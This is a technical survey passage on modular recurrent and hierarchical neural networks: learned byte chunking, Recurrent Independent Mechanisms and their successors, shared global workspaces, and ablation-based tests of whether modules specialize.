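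The evidence about phrases is mostly examples. The second level of H-Net grouped "the backbone", which could be a phrase, and "such as", a common pair of words but not a complete phrase. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) gives a counterexample, in which an H-Net with 1.3 billion parameters split "checking" after "ch" and joined "ecking" to the following "the".

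Prediction can improve without linguistic boundaries. In *SOMBRERO*, Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026) measured whether chunks start where the next byte is hard to predict. Their score, boundary enrichment, divides the average surprisal at chunk starts by the average over all bytes, where surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct byte. A value of 1 means that bytes at chunk starts are no harder to predict than average. To test whether a score could arise by chance, they shifted the whole pattern of boundaries along the text, which preserves the spacing but breaks the connection with the content.

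In a network of about a billion parameters, H-Net had an enrichment of only 1.19, yet reached 0.670 bits per byte, compared with 0.889 for chunks of equal size. SOMBRERO, which adds a loss that pulls boundaries toward hard bytes and changes how H-Net smooths its chunks, raised enrichment to 3.04 and improved the score to 0.657. At 2.2 billion parameters, both scored 0.613, although enrichment was 2.00 for H-Net and 3.13 for SOMBRERO. Neitemeier and colleagues suspect that stronger encoders and decoders make the exact position of boundaries less important.

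Training can move boundaries away from morphemes. One of Vemula and Krishnamurthy's models divided a Tamil word correctly at step 450 but incorrectly by step 7,150. A hierarchy may also be unnecessary for understanding how words are built. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) found that models processing every byte at full depth beat several word-level hierarchies on tests of character knowledge. It recommends hierarchies mainly for their speed and low memory use.

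*Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (Haltiuk, 2026) proposes that a byte-level model's predictions and its boundaries can change almost independently. This is still a hypothesis, but the results from the HM-LSTM and SOMBRERO also suggest it. If it is correct, the boundaries show where the network uses its computation but reveal little about what it has learned about grammar.

Some recent models also learn their boundaries from examples. *The Right Byte First* (2026) describes a version of H-Net that learned to copy the token boundaries of an existing language model, and another design that uses parts of speech to guide its chunks toward words. When the boundaries in such models match words, the match is a result of this training.

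### Before claiming a match with grammar

1. Check what supervised the boundaries. Trees, tokens or parts of speech in the training signal rule out a claim of discovery.
2. Choose the layer, the threshold and the stopping point on separate sentences. The choice of layer alone moved the ON-LSTM's score from 20% to 48%.
3. Train the network several times and report the spread of the grammar scores, along with the prediction scores.
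4. Score right-branching, left-branching, balanced and random trees with the same code and the same treatment of punctuation.
5. Give the tree-reading procedure random numbers, and check that it can produce every tree.
6. Apply the same procedure to an ordinary network that predicts equally well. If its trees are as good, the imposed hierarchy is not the reason for the match.
7. Include a language that branches mostly to the left, such as Japanese.
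8. For boundaries within text, report both precision and recall, score those inside words separately, and compare them with spaces and with the same pattern shifted along the text.
9. Move the boundaries, or erase the high-ranking units in the middle of a clause, and see whether agreement suffers more than after an equally large random change. Without this test, the hierarchy may resemble grammar while the network relies on something else.

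## Letting modules compete for input: Recurrent Independent Mechanisms

The slow modules of a clockwork network update on a fixed schedule, whatever the input. In Recurrent Independent Mechanisms (RIMs), the architecture Goyal and colleagues introduced in 2019, the input helps determine which modules update. At every step the modules compete for the input, and only the winners update their states.

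The design is based on the hypothesis that the world consists largely of processes that run on their own and only occasionally affect each other. Gravity acts on two balls in the air, for example, but each follows its own path unless they collide. The idea comes from research on causation, where two processes can be independent even if the quantities they govern are correlated, as long as changing the rules of one doesn't change the rules of the other. Rain and traffic jams tend to occur together, but a change in the climate would not alter how drivers respond to rain.

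If each process had its own module, a change to one process would disrupt only that module, and the rest of the network would keep working. This requires processes that are separate enough and training that matches each one to a module. Competition is meant to produce this match, because a module that wins whenever a certain pattern appears gets most of the training on that pattern.

### One step of the network

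The hidden state consists of K modules, and h_k,t is the state of module k after step t. A step has four stages.

First, each module reads the input by attention. The input is a table X with one row per element, plus a row of zeros called the null input. Module k computes a query from its own previous state and compares it with a key for each row:

a_k = softmax(h_k,t-1 Q_k (X E)ᵀ / √d),  r_k = a_k X V

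Q_k, E and V are learned matrices, d is the length of a key, a_k holds the module's attention weights, and r_k is what the module reads.

Second, the network ranks the modules by how little attention they pay to the null input and activates a fixed number of them. Third, each active module updates with its own LSTM or GRU, and each inactive module keeps its state:

h̃_k = LSTM_k(h_k,t-1, r_k) if k is active, and h̃_k = h_k,t-1 otherwise

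Fourth, each active module reads from all the modules, including the inactive ones, which may hold useful information from earlier:

h_k,t = h̃_k + softmax(q_k Kᵀ / √d) V′

Here q_k is a second query from module k, and K and V′ hold keys and values from every module's state. Inactive modules skip this stage.

The null input works as a fixed standard of comparison. Its key is all zeros, so its score is always 0. If there is one real input with score s, the module's weight on that input is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Here are four modules, of which two can be active:

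| Module | Score | Weight on the input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | Updates |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | Updates |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | Keeps its state |
| 4 | −1 | 0.27 | Keeps its state |

Exactly two modules update even if the input matters to all four or to none. Goyal and colleagues leave varying this number to future work. The modules also compete only over which of them update, so two active modules can read the same part of the input. In a variant for images, the modules compete for each position separately.

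Despite the name, the modules are not dynamically independent. Each LSTM receives only its own module's previous state, so the recurrent weights are block-diagonal, but the fourth stage passes information between modules at every step. Removing that stage would not make the modules independent, because the competition also couples them. If a different state had given module 3 a score of 1.5, module 2 would have lost its place and kept its old state. Module 2's next state therefore depends on module 3's state even when neither reads from the other.

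Ablating an active module can let a previously inactive one update in its place, so the analyst has to decide whether to allow the replacement or leave one fewer module active.

### The original experiments

Goyal and colleagues mostly tested whether RIMs keep working when conditions change after training. In the copying task, the network reads ten random digits, then a run of zeros, then a signal to reproduce the digits. After training with 50 zeros, RIMs had an error of 0.00 with 200 zeros, while LSTMs had errors of 3.56 to 4.32. Assigning equal probability to the nine possible digits would give an error of about 2.2, so the LSTMs were giving high probability to wrong digits. The task suits RIMs because inactive modules carry the digits through the run of zeros unchanged.

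In another test, the networks learned to classify handwritten digits by reading them pixel by pixel at 14 by 14, and were then tested on larger versions. Goyal and colleagues expected the modules that store information about the digit to stay inactive over blank regions. RIMs reached 73.4% accuracy at 19 by 19. Mittal, Lamb and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks*, got 67.1% for RIMs on the same test. They also ran a version with small color photographs, using 16 by 16 images for training. The last two rows of the table show their own extensions of RIMs.

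| Network | Digits, 19×19 | Digits, 24×24 | Photographs, 24×24 | Photographs, 32×32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 42.3 | 25.2 | 44.0 | 32.2 |
| Two-layer LSTM with attention | 47.5 | 31.0 | 51.5 | 40.0 |
| RIMs | 67.1 | 38.1 | 51.4 | 40.1 |
| Two-layer RIMs | 72.0 | 50.3 | 54.6 | 46.8 |
| BRIMs | 74.2 | 51.4 | 57.7 | 52.2 |

RIMs clearly beat the LSTM with attention on images of digits but only matched it on photographs, even though that LSTM had no competing modules. The digit images have large blank areas that a module can usefully ignore, much like the gap in the copying task, while photographs have few.

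The bouncing-ball task most closely matches the hypothesis about the world. The network receives 15 frames of video and predicts the frames that follow. RIMs trained on four balls predicted the motion of six to eight balls better than an LSTM did, and RIMs trained on six to eight balls also transferred to four. Doubling the LSTM from 256 to 512 units barely narrowed the gap. When a curtain hid part of the scene, both RIMs and the LSTM kept track of the balls behind it.

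The Half-Cheetah experiment isolates the effect of competition better than the others. Half-Cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner that the networks learned to control by imitating an expert. Goyal and colleagues then added noise to its joints.

| Network | Reward without noise | Reward with noise |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5,400 | 2,500 |
| RIMs, 3 of 6 modules active | 5,300 | 3,800 |
| RIMs, all 6 modules active | 5,500 | 2,700 |
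| RIMs without input attention | 5,400 | 3,200 |

All four did about equally well without noise. With noise, RIMs had a large advantage when half the modules were active and almost none when all were active. Dividing the state into modules that can exchange information was therefore not enough to produce this advantage.

On Atari video games, RIMs replaced the LSTM in a standard reinforcement-learning agent with no other changes. The agent with RIMs scored higher in 35 of the 41 games in the published table, tied in one and scored lower in five. RIMs scored 230,000 points to the LSTM's 26,000 in Demon Attack, but 1,800 to the LSTM's 13,000 in Kangaroo. Each score is an average of only three runs, which is few for reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison on 30 games, removing the input attention, and with it the competition between modules, made the agent worse in 11 games and substantially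 better in one, with no clear difference in the rest.

An appendix covers translation models that Goyal and colleagues trained on news articles and parliamentary text and tested on transcribed talks. RIMs scored 23.7 BLEU from English to German, compared with 21.3 for an LSTM of similar size and 22.9 for a Transformer. Training on French as well raised the RIMs' score to 24.2 and lowered the LSTM's to 20.4. This fits the idea that separate modules reduce interference between tasks, but the appendix doesn't show how much scores varied between runs.

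Modules helped less with predicting text. Mittal and colleagues report a perplexity of 41.8 for an LSTM on Wikipedia articles and 38.1 for two-layer RIMs. A relational memory core, whose memory slots exchange information freely at every step, scored 38.3 without competition or separate update rules. Mittal and colleagues note that a better-tuned version of this core outperforms every network in their comparison.

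### Evidence that the modules do separate jobs

The results so far measure performance, mostly generalization. A network could pass all of these tests with modules whose functions overlap heavily. Even the Half-Cheetah result shows only that competition helps, not that the winning modules have distinct functions.

The ablations on the copying task suggest that the modules do not function independently. When Goyal and colleagues removed communication between modules, the network could no longer copy well, so the modules depended on each other even for this simple task. A network with a single module had an error of only 0.2. Even one module differs from an ordinary LSTM, because it can also read its own state by attention. Most of the advantage on this task seems to come from the attention rather than from having several modules.

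Goyal and colleagues tested whether the active modules matched the objects in the input. They divided the bouncing-ball video into six horizontal strips, showed each module only one strip, and allowed four modules to be active at a time. Early in training, the active modules were usually the ones whose strips contained balls. This match weakened as training went on, and they suggest that a trained network can predict a ball's motion without constant input about it.

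That is plausible, since predicting the path of a freely moving ball requires no new input until the ball hits something. But the modules also exchange information, so another module might have taken over part of the prediction. Probing each module for the position of each ball would help distinguish the two explanations. The early match shows that competition can select modules whose strips contain a ball. Because each module already had its own strip, it doesn't show that modules can pick out objects without being assigned a place.

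In the most direct test, reported in the last part of the appendix, Goyal and colleagues trained networks to predict videos of moving digits, then removed one module at a time. With two of four or two of five modules active, the predictions remained fairly good. With three of four, three of five or four of five active, the modules had adapted to each other, and removing one made the predictions worse. With all modules active, the network failed after the removal. Other networks, including LSTMs and Transformers, also failed after a similar removal.

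This result addresses only half of the definition of functional independence. It shows that the remaining modules still work without the missing one, but not that the missing one had a distinct function. Losing a module would also do little harm if several modules held copies of the same information. A fuller test would remove each module in turn and measure the prediction of each digit separately, to see whether the prediction gets worse for one digit but not the other. The published evidence consists of example videos without scores, so it can't show whether this happens.

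Module size is another reason for doubt. Goyal and colleagues report that a large module can easily dominate the others, while modules of about 100 units have to work together. Their networks for the copying task had six modules of 100 units each.

### Changing how modules learn and where they read

The first successors kept the competition between modules and changed other parts of the method. *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Madan, Ke and colleagues, 2021) changed only the training. In Meta-RIMs, a fast loop trains the modules' own weights on short stretches of experience. A slower loop trains the attention weights, which determine which modules win and which modules read from each other, on stretches four times as long. The idea is that skills may need to change quickly in a new environment, while the way they fit together stays the same.

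The idea was tested on agents that explore simple grid worlds. In one task, an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents trained in the smallest rooms and were then tested in larger ones without further training.

| Network | Success in larger rooms | Success in the largest rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-RIMs | 100% | 47% |
| LSTM | 100% | 19% |
| Plain RIMs | 89% | 2% |

Plain RIMs did worse than the LSTM at the kind of transfer they were designed for. Training the modules quickly and attention slowly accounts for the improvement over plain RIMs, but an LSTM also learned better when Madan and colleagues trained parts of it at two speeds, so the benefit isn't specific to modules. The method worked less well when attention learned quickly and the modules slowly, or when the researchers simply gave the attention weights a lower learning rate.

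Madan and colleagues also found that, in a memory task, module 5 was always active when the agent was about to reach the goal, and module 2 was active near the junction at the end of a hallway. But three of the five modules were active at every step, so the average module was active 60% of the time. A module's activity during an event therefore means little unless we also know how often it was active at other times.

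Madan and colleagues then switched off active modules at random. Twenty episodes took 192 frames with all three active modules, 243 with two and 2,179 with one. They interpret this as evidence that the modules have specific roles. The results are at least as consistent with partial redundancy, because losing one module slowed the agent by only about a quarter, and the large slowdown came after losing a second. The frame count measures only overall speed, so it can't show which job a module did.

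Mittal and colleagues' Bidirectional RIMs (BRIMs) stack two layers of competing modules and connect them in both directions. Each module uses attention to select among the null input, the current state of the layer below and the previous state of the layer above. Information from the layer above can then help when the input is unclear, just as knowing a room helps someone who enters it in the dark.

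The trained network used these top-down connections sparingly. On average, only 2.9% of attention went to the upper layer, though for 95% of images the network drew on it strongly at least five times. The upper layer's share of attention rose when Mittal and colleagues replaced pixels with random values. On digits at new resolutions, most of the improvement over RIMs came from the second layer, since two-layer RIMs without top-down connections did almost as well as BRIMs. The top-down connections mattered more on photographs.

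There is some evidence that the layers have different roles. When BRIMs predicted videos of moving digits, a probe could read the digits' positions with 88% accuracy from the upper layer and 58% from the lower one. On single-layer RIMs, its accuracy was 82%. As with HRM, the network may not use the information that the probe can read. And because Mittal and colleagues probed whole layers, the result doesn't show what individual modules held.

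### Sharing rules between modules

In RIMs, each module has its own state and its own weights. If two identical balls bounce around a box, two modules have to learn the same physics separately. *Object Files and Schemata* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2020) separates the states from the weights. Its network, SCOFF, has several object files, which hold states, and several schemata, which are sets of weights that any object file can use.

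At each step, object file k reads its part of the input, z_k, and tries out every schema j:

h_kj = GRU_j(z_k, h_k,t-1)

Each object file then keeps the candidate state that best matches a query from its previous state. Two ghosts in a video game can therefore use the same schema while their positions stay in separate object files. A ghost can also switch to another schema when it becomes frightened.

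Swapping two object files along with their contents doesn't change the network's behavior, so an analyst won't find a fixed function in any one object file. The schema determines the function, and the object file records which object the schema currently applies to. An analyst can patch either the state or the choice of schema, and the two interventions test different things.

The schemata were easy to interpret in simple cases. When a single ball could move in three ways, each of three schemata came to handle one of them. In the adding problem, one schema handled the flagged numbers and the other handled the rest. In both tests, the network had as many schemata as there were kinds of event, which made a one-to-one match more likely. When SCOFF had ten schemata for more complicated scenes of bouncing balls, it used three or four and predicted about as well as a network with four.

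Sharing rules also helped networks generalize. *Object Files and Schemata* trained networks to add two or four flagged numbers in sequences of 50 and tested them on ten numbers in sequences of 200. The average error was 11.4 for an LSTM, 0.89 for RIMs and 0.05 for SCOFF. In a maze with larger rooms than in training, SCOFF reached the goal in 82% of attempts, compared with 74% for a GRU with the same number of parameters.

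A possible drawback is that shared rules again allow modules to hold mixtures of jobs, as in the sum-and-difference arrangement from the first section. Competition for parts of the input should make such mixtures less likely, but even when a schema clearly handles one kind of motion, each object file may not follow just one object.

Slot State Space Models, or SlotSSMs, take shared rules further and drop the competition to update. Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Slot State Space Models*, divide the state into modules called slots, all with the same weights. An encoder gives slot k its own input s_k,t, and the slot updates by

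h_k,t = A(s_k,t) h_k,t-1 + B(s_k,t) s_k,t

The matrices A and B depend only on that slot's input. Slots exchange information by attention after this update, and the result goes to the next layer, not back into the states. The slots within a layer are therefore dynamically independent, unlike the modules in RIMs. Training can also run in parallel over the sequence. But A is diagonal, as in Mamba, so a single layer has the limits on state tracking described earlier.

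For tasks that involve separate objects, Jiang and colleagues brought back competition in another form. In this version's encoder, the attention weights for each piece of the input add up to 1 across the slots, so a slot that takes more of a piece leaves less for the others. In RIMs, the weights add up to 1 across the pieces of the input, so several modules can take the same piece.

They tested both versions on videos in which larger objects can cover a small one, and the network must predict where the small one ends up. Without pretraining, accuracy was 10% for a single undivided state, 26% for SlotSSMs and 62% for the version with competition. That version also reads the original input again at every layer, so competition may not explain all of the improvement.

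### Replications and recent uses

Most reruns of RIMs come from groups that include some of the original authors. Jiang and colleagues came closest to an independent test, using six modules with four active, as in the original. On bouncing balls, their RIMs predicted better than networks with a single undivided state but worse than SlotSSMs. The RIMs had more parameters than the other networks.

In a harder test, the network saw small patches of a video one at a time and had to work out which colors each ball had flashed. RIMs failed at every length, from 80 patches up. Jiang and colleagues suspect that separate weights for each module made training difficult. A recurrent network whose modules shared weights did well at 80 and 160 patches and got much worse beyond 320. But every module in that network also updated at every step, so either change could explain the improvement.

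RIMs have had little visible use recently. *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) uses the BRIMs update in an agent that learns to predict its surroundings as it explores. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) applies competition to non-recurrent layers in a network that sorts images into 100 classes. Each of its four modules became the main one for 23 to 28 classes, and removing a module hurt performance on its own classes more than on the rest. This is better evidence of specialization than anything published for RIMs, because it ties each module to particular classes. It is still unclear whether competition would do the same for modules that carry a state. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) found that modular systems trained end to end generally fall short of the best possible specialization.

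### How many modules, and how many active

Goyal and colleagues mostly used six modules with three to five active, and Madan and colleagues used five with three active. Mittal and colleagues recommend activating about half, which also gives the network the most combinations of modules. With six modules, there are 20 ways to choose three, 15 ways to choose four and one way to choose all six. The module-dropping test gives an analyst reason to activate even fewer, since three active modules out of five already depended heavily on each other.

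Having too few active modules makes training harder. If the network can't fit its training data but improves when one more module is active, the number was too low. With too many active, the network behaves like an undivided one. It fits the training data well but loses its advantage under new conditions, as with the six active modules in Half-Cheetah, and removing any module disrupts the whole network. A version with all modules active is therefore a useful control. If it generalizes as well as the others, the competition isn't improving generalization.

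The task can also set a minimum number of active modules. As in a clockwork network, a variable that can change at any step needs a module that reads every input. In RIMs, that module must win the competition for input at every step, so it always takes up one of the active places.

Spare modules waste memory but may otherwise be harmless, as the unused schemata in SCOFF were. The greater danger is that one module takes over. Jiang and colleagues found that SAVi, an older recurrent network with slots, tended to put the whole scene into a single slot after long training. The validation loss did not reveal this, so they had to inspect the results by eye to decide when to stop training. When modules compete, it is therefore worth recording both the loss and how often each module is active throughout training.

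## Connecting modules through a shared workspace

In RIMs, every active module can read from every other module, so an analyst tracing how information moves between them has to record a separate exchange for each pair. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) replaces these exchanges with a small memory that some modules write to and all modules read from. The idea comes from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) describes the theory as holding that specialized processes in the mind compete for space in a limited store, which broadcasts its contents back to them, and that information becomes conscious when it is in that store.

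### Writing and reading

The workspace is a table M with one row per memory slot, and it persists from step to step. In the version for RIMs, the modules first compete for the input as before, and the winners update their states and write to the workspace. Each slot computes a query and compares it with keys from the winners and from the old slots:

M̃ = softmax(M W_q (R W_e)ᵀ / √d) R W_v

R has one row for each old slot and one for each winning module. Two gates, I and F, then blend the result with the old contents, much as in an LSTM:

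M_t = I * tanh(M̃) + F * M_(t-1)

Finally, every module reads from the slots and adds the result to its state:

h_k ← h_k + softmax(h_k V_q (M_t V_e)ᵀ / √d) M_t V_v

All modules share the learned matrices W and V.

The competition to write can be soft or hard. Suppose three modules have scores of 2, 1 and 0 for a slot. If we ignore the slot's old contents, soft competition gives them shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Hard competition that lets only the top two modules write gives them shares of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.

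In the original RIMs, a module that lost the competition kept its state unchanged, but with the shared workspace, the broadcast changes every module's state at every step. Goyal and colleagues are inconsistent about what the modules write to the workspace. In the main text they describe modules writing their states, but in their pseudocode for RIMs, modules write what they have just read from the input. If the pseudocode is followed, a module cannot directly share what it remembers from earlier steps.

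A workspace needs fewer connections than pairwise communication when there are many modules. Ten modules have 10 × 9 = 90 directed pairs, whereas two slots need at most 20 write links and 20 read links. With a hundred modules, there are 9,900 pairs and at most 400 links. In small networks, a workspace can need more connections. One of the published RIMs setups has six modules and four slots, which makes 48 links instead of 30 pairs. More importantly, a workspace limits what the modules can exchange, because everything has to fit into the same few slots.

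### Results with recurrent modules

In the most informative experiment, Goyal and colleagues varied the number of slots in the workspace. They added the workspace to SCOFF, the network whose object files share update rules, and trained the network to predict videos of bouncing balls. The ARI score in the table measures how well the network separated the balls into different modules (1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

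| Communication | ARI | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| 2 slots | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| 4 slots | 0.49 | 0.059 |
| 5 slots | 0.92 | 0.035 |
| 8 slots | 0.89 | 0.039 |
| 10 slots | 0.35 | 0.080 |

Five slots cut the error by more than half and separated the balls far better than pairwise communication did. Two slots were worse than pairwise communication, and ten were hardly better. Goyal and colleagues take this as evidence that the channel has to be narrow. But capacity grew by only a quarter between eight slots and ten, so it is hard to explain the sudden drop in performance by capacity. A training failure might also have caused it.

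In a similar test with RIMs, the networks received ten frames and predicted the next 35. The workspace version predicted better than plain RIMs, an LSTM and a relational memory core, and its advantage grew with the number of balls and the length of the prediction.

Each agent had ten modules and trained on one Atari game, then another. Across 36 pairs of games, the median ratio of the workspace agent's performance to that of plain RIMs was 1.13 on the first game and 1.11 on the second. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the workspace led to a better division of knowledge among the modules, but they did not examine the modules to check.

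### Results with Transformers

In a Transformer, each position in the input acts as a module, and the workspace replaces the attention between positions. The gains were mostly small. In one test, the network had to locate an object in a video where other objects sometimes covered it. Accuracy was 71.3% with soft competition, 71.1% with hard competition and 70.8% with ordinary attention, and the results varied by up to 0.4 points between runs.

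Goyal and colleagues trained Transformers with four modules per layer on Wikipedia articles. Hard competition, which let two of the four modules write to the workspace, gave the lowest perplexity, followed by soft competition and then pairwise communication. So neither kind of competition is clearly better in general.

The same kind of modular Transformer also learned to draw rows of handwritten digits pixel by pixel. One module was active for every pixel when modules communicated in pairs, whereas with a two-slot workspace, one module mostly drew digits and two others drew different parts of the background. This is direct evidence of a division of labor, though Goyal and colleagues show it for only four images.

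Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026) provide an independent check in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*. They built their own workspace Transformer and tested it on Sort-of-CLEVR, a set of questions about simple shapes in images. It scored 94.7%, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary Transformer and 95.5% for FiLM, a convolutional network with no workspace.

### Narrower channels

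*Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2021) restricts the messages instead of the number of slots. It divides each message into G segments and replaces each segment with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of L vectors that all modules share. There are L^G possible messages, so a message carries at most G log₂ L bits. With 16 codes and eight segments, the limit is 32 bits, the size of one standard floating-point number. Two extra loss terms pull each segment and its chosen code toward each other.

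Liu and colleagues applied this to RIMs by discretizing what each module receives from the others. The network became much better at adding numbers when the gap before the answer differed from training, and moderately better at recognizing digits at new resolutions. On the adding task, discretizing the inputs or the state updates instead helped much less, so the benefit seems to depend on restricting communication between modules.

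They also tested a Transformer on Sort-of-CLEVR. Accuracy on questions about two objects rose from 76.0% to 88.0% with eight segments. With one segment, it averaged 80.5% and varied widely between runs. However, the baseline was weak compared with Willems and colleagues' ordinary Transformer, which reached 98.3% on two-object questions in their own version of the task.

Willems and colleagues' own network, SyncNet, has six recurrent modules, each with its own GRU, and a seventh that produces the answer without seeing the image. Each module j sends a message m_j of only four numbers and has a phase z_j, a direction in d dimensions. Module k receives

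r_k = (1/6) Σ_(j≠k) m_j (z_j · z_k)

Two modules exchange messages at full strength when their phases point the same way and exchange nothing when their phases are at right angles. Since at most d directions can all be at right angles to each other, d limits how many messages a module can keep separate.

SyncNet did best on tests that required it to recombine familiar objects in new pairs. On the hardest version, it scored 72.9%, 5.1 points above the next best network. Choosing what to read by content instead of phase worked about as well (70.2% and 72.5% in two variants), so the phases probably don't explain the advantage. The narrow channel hurt performance on Sort-of-CLEVR questions about three objects, where SyncNet scored 78.9%, compared with 82.9% for the ordinary Transformer and 85.4% for the workspace version.

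### Less influence, but a common code

Modules that share a workspace are still dynamically dependent on one another, because each module's next state depends on what the others have written. The workspace can limit how much they depend on one another, and with discrete messages the limit is exact. If we fix a module's own state and input, the message it receives can take only L^G values, where L is the number of codes and G is the number of segments. In RIMs, the other modules can also determine whether it wins the competition for input, which adds one bit. With 16 codes and eight segments, the others can therefore contribute at most 33 bits to its next state.

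Modules may become entangled even when communication between them is tightly limited. In Béna and Goodman's 2021 experiments, each module had to pass on only one bit, whether its digit was odd or even. By two of their three measures, the modules began to specialize only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between them remained (fewer than 100 in each direction).

Broadcasting also pushes the modules toward a common code. The same matrices convert every module's contribution into slot contents, and all modules read the same slots, so a message in a private format would be of little use. Goyal and colleagues consider this an advantage. In their example of a car, a warning should have the same effect whether it comes from a module for sound or one for vision. Liu and colleagues add that a shared code should make it easier to replace one module with another. But the modules have to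 learn the code together, so if training changes how one module writes, all the modules that read its messages may have to adapt.

Sharing a code for messages doesn't necessarily make modules alike. SyncNet's modules all convert their states into messages in the same way, but they were not interchangeable. When Willems and colleagues moved image regions to different modules in a trained network, accuracy fell by 32 points on Sort-of-CLEVR and 23 on the test with new pairs. None of these studies measured whether broadcasting makes the modules' internal states more similar than pairwise communication does.

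### Reading the messages

A workspace appeals to analysts mainly because it gathers the communication between modules in one place. If the modules have no other way to communicate, recording the workspace's slots at every step captures everything they exchange. Goyal and colleagues recorded which modules were active but did not decode the slots.

*Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (2025) uses a shared workspace to carry out operations in sequence, and *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes others that connect vision and language networks or are built into pretrained language models. But He and Wu (2026) point out in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* that researchers have mostly judged trained workspaces by performance and ablation, which don't reveal what the messages contain.

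He and Wu recorded the messages between modules in a small language model and tested their effects. The model has four recurrent modules that communicate only through a shared workspace, which broadcasts 640 numbers. One module reads who holds each object, and another reads where each person is, so a question such as "Where is the football?" requires both. The model answered 98% of these questions correctly with the workspace on and 21–27% with it off.

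The first module could be sending the holder's name, which the second then looks up. In versions where the first module can read both sets of facts, it could also be sending the finished answer. He and Wu separated these possibilities by patching in a message from another input:

| | Football | Jeff | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | Jeff has it | In the room | In the hospital |
| Source of the patched message | Bill has it | – | In the kitchen |

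If the new message has no effect on the network, the output should be "room". If the message contains the answer, the output should be "kitchen". If the message identifies Bill and the second module looks up his location in its own memory, the output should be "hospital". The network gave this third kind of answer in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without the patch.

He and Wu decoded one kind of message by its effect, which is still far from a full account of what the modules send each other. They also found that the same design can learn to send finished answers. They let the first module read both sets of facts and scrambled the second module's facts on a quarter of the training questions that needed both sets. After this training, the messages mostly carried the answer itself. They could not distinguish the two kinds of network with an ordinary patch, in which the looked-up answer and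 the sent answer are the same word.

Recording a single message may also not be enough. In a workspace modeled on Goyal and colleagues' design, with four slots of 160 numbers, patching one message produced the looked-up answer in 235 of 512 cases in one network and 213 of 512 in another. Patching three successive messages raised these counts to 432 and 416, so the information was spread over several writes.

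Discrete messages should be easier to catalog, because an analyst can list every time a code appears. *Codebook Features* (2023) applies discrete codes to hidden states for this kind of analysis. In Liu and colleagues' version of RIMs, though, the codes describe what a module receives after attention has mixed the senders' messages, so an analyst can't tell from a code where the information came from.

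### Too small, too large or ignored

A workspace is probably too small if adding slots improves predictions, or if the network does worse than with pairwise communication, as SCOFF did with two slots. The network's errors should also be concentrated where the task combines information from several modules. In SyncNet, raising d from two to four increased accuracy on three-object questions from 56% to 79%.

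If the workspace is too large, the modules' roles may blur, as they did in SCOFF with ten slots. In that case, removing slots leaves accuracy unchanged or improves it. Counting slots can overstate how much of the workspace is in use, so *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (2026) proposes measuring how many distinguishable routes the workspace supports and comparing that number with the workspace's size.

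It is easy to miss that modules don't use the workspace, because the model can still be perfectly accurate. He and Wu trained a model in which one module could read all the facts and the output layer could read the workspace directly. It answered every test question correctly, but zeroing the broadcast to the modules or replacing it with one from another input changed none of 2,048 answers.

Zeroing alone can also make a workspace look ignored when it isn't. In another experiment, He and Wu added a second route between the modules and switched the workspace off for half of the training examples. In the two resulting networks, zeroing the workspace reduced the number of correct answers out of 512 by only 22 and 6, whereas replacing its contents with those from another input reduced it by 96 and 84. The networks had learned to work with an empty workspace, but they still used the messages when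 there were any.

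## Testing whether trained modules are independent

The wiring doesn't determine whether modules do separate jobs, so a designer has to test this after training. No single test is enough. A reasonable procedure is to name the subtasks, remove each module in turn, patch states between inputs, probe each module for the others' variables, and measure how strongly the modules affect each other. The designer would then repeat these steps across training runs and on a network without modules.

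### Naming the subtasks

Each subtask needs its own score. For a network that follows two balls, this can be the prediction error for each ball. The total error doesn't show which ball the network has lost track of. The subtasks must also vary separately in the test data, because if the balls always move together, no test can show which one a module follows.

Before testing for independence, it helps to write down what information the modules need to exchange. In a task designed by Béna and Goodman, each of two recurrent modules receives one handwritten digit. The network must output one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if one is odd and the other even. Each module can do its part by recognizing its own digit and sending a single bit that indicates whether the digit is odd or even. The modules can therefore exchange some information and still divide the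 work cleanly.

### Removing each module

Ablation shows which subtasks suffer without a module. Suppose that removing a module costs a points on subtask 1 and b points on subtask 2. Béna and Goodman used this formula in 2021 to turn such pairs of numbers into a specialization score:

specialization = (a − b) / (a + b)

The score is 1 if the module matters only for subtask 1, −1 if it matters only for subtask 2, and 0 if it matters equally for both. The numbers in the table are invented. All four networks have the same wiring and 98% accuracy on each of two yes-or-no subtasks, so accuracy on either subtask can fall 48 points before it reaches the 50% expected from guessing.

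| Network | Points lost without A | Points lost without B | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 43 and 2 | 3 and 39 | 0.91 | −0.86 |
| Mixed | 25 and 22 | 21 and 26 | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Lopsided | 43 and 2 | 40 and 5 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Redundant | 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

In the divided network, the score for A is (43 − 2)/(43 + 2) = 0.91. In the mixed network, it is (25 − 22)/(25 + 22) = 0.06, although the wiring is identical.

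Module A also scores 0.91 in the lopsided network, but module B matters for the same subtask there. Subtask 1 is easier to disrupt, so this is not a double dissociation.

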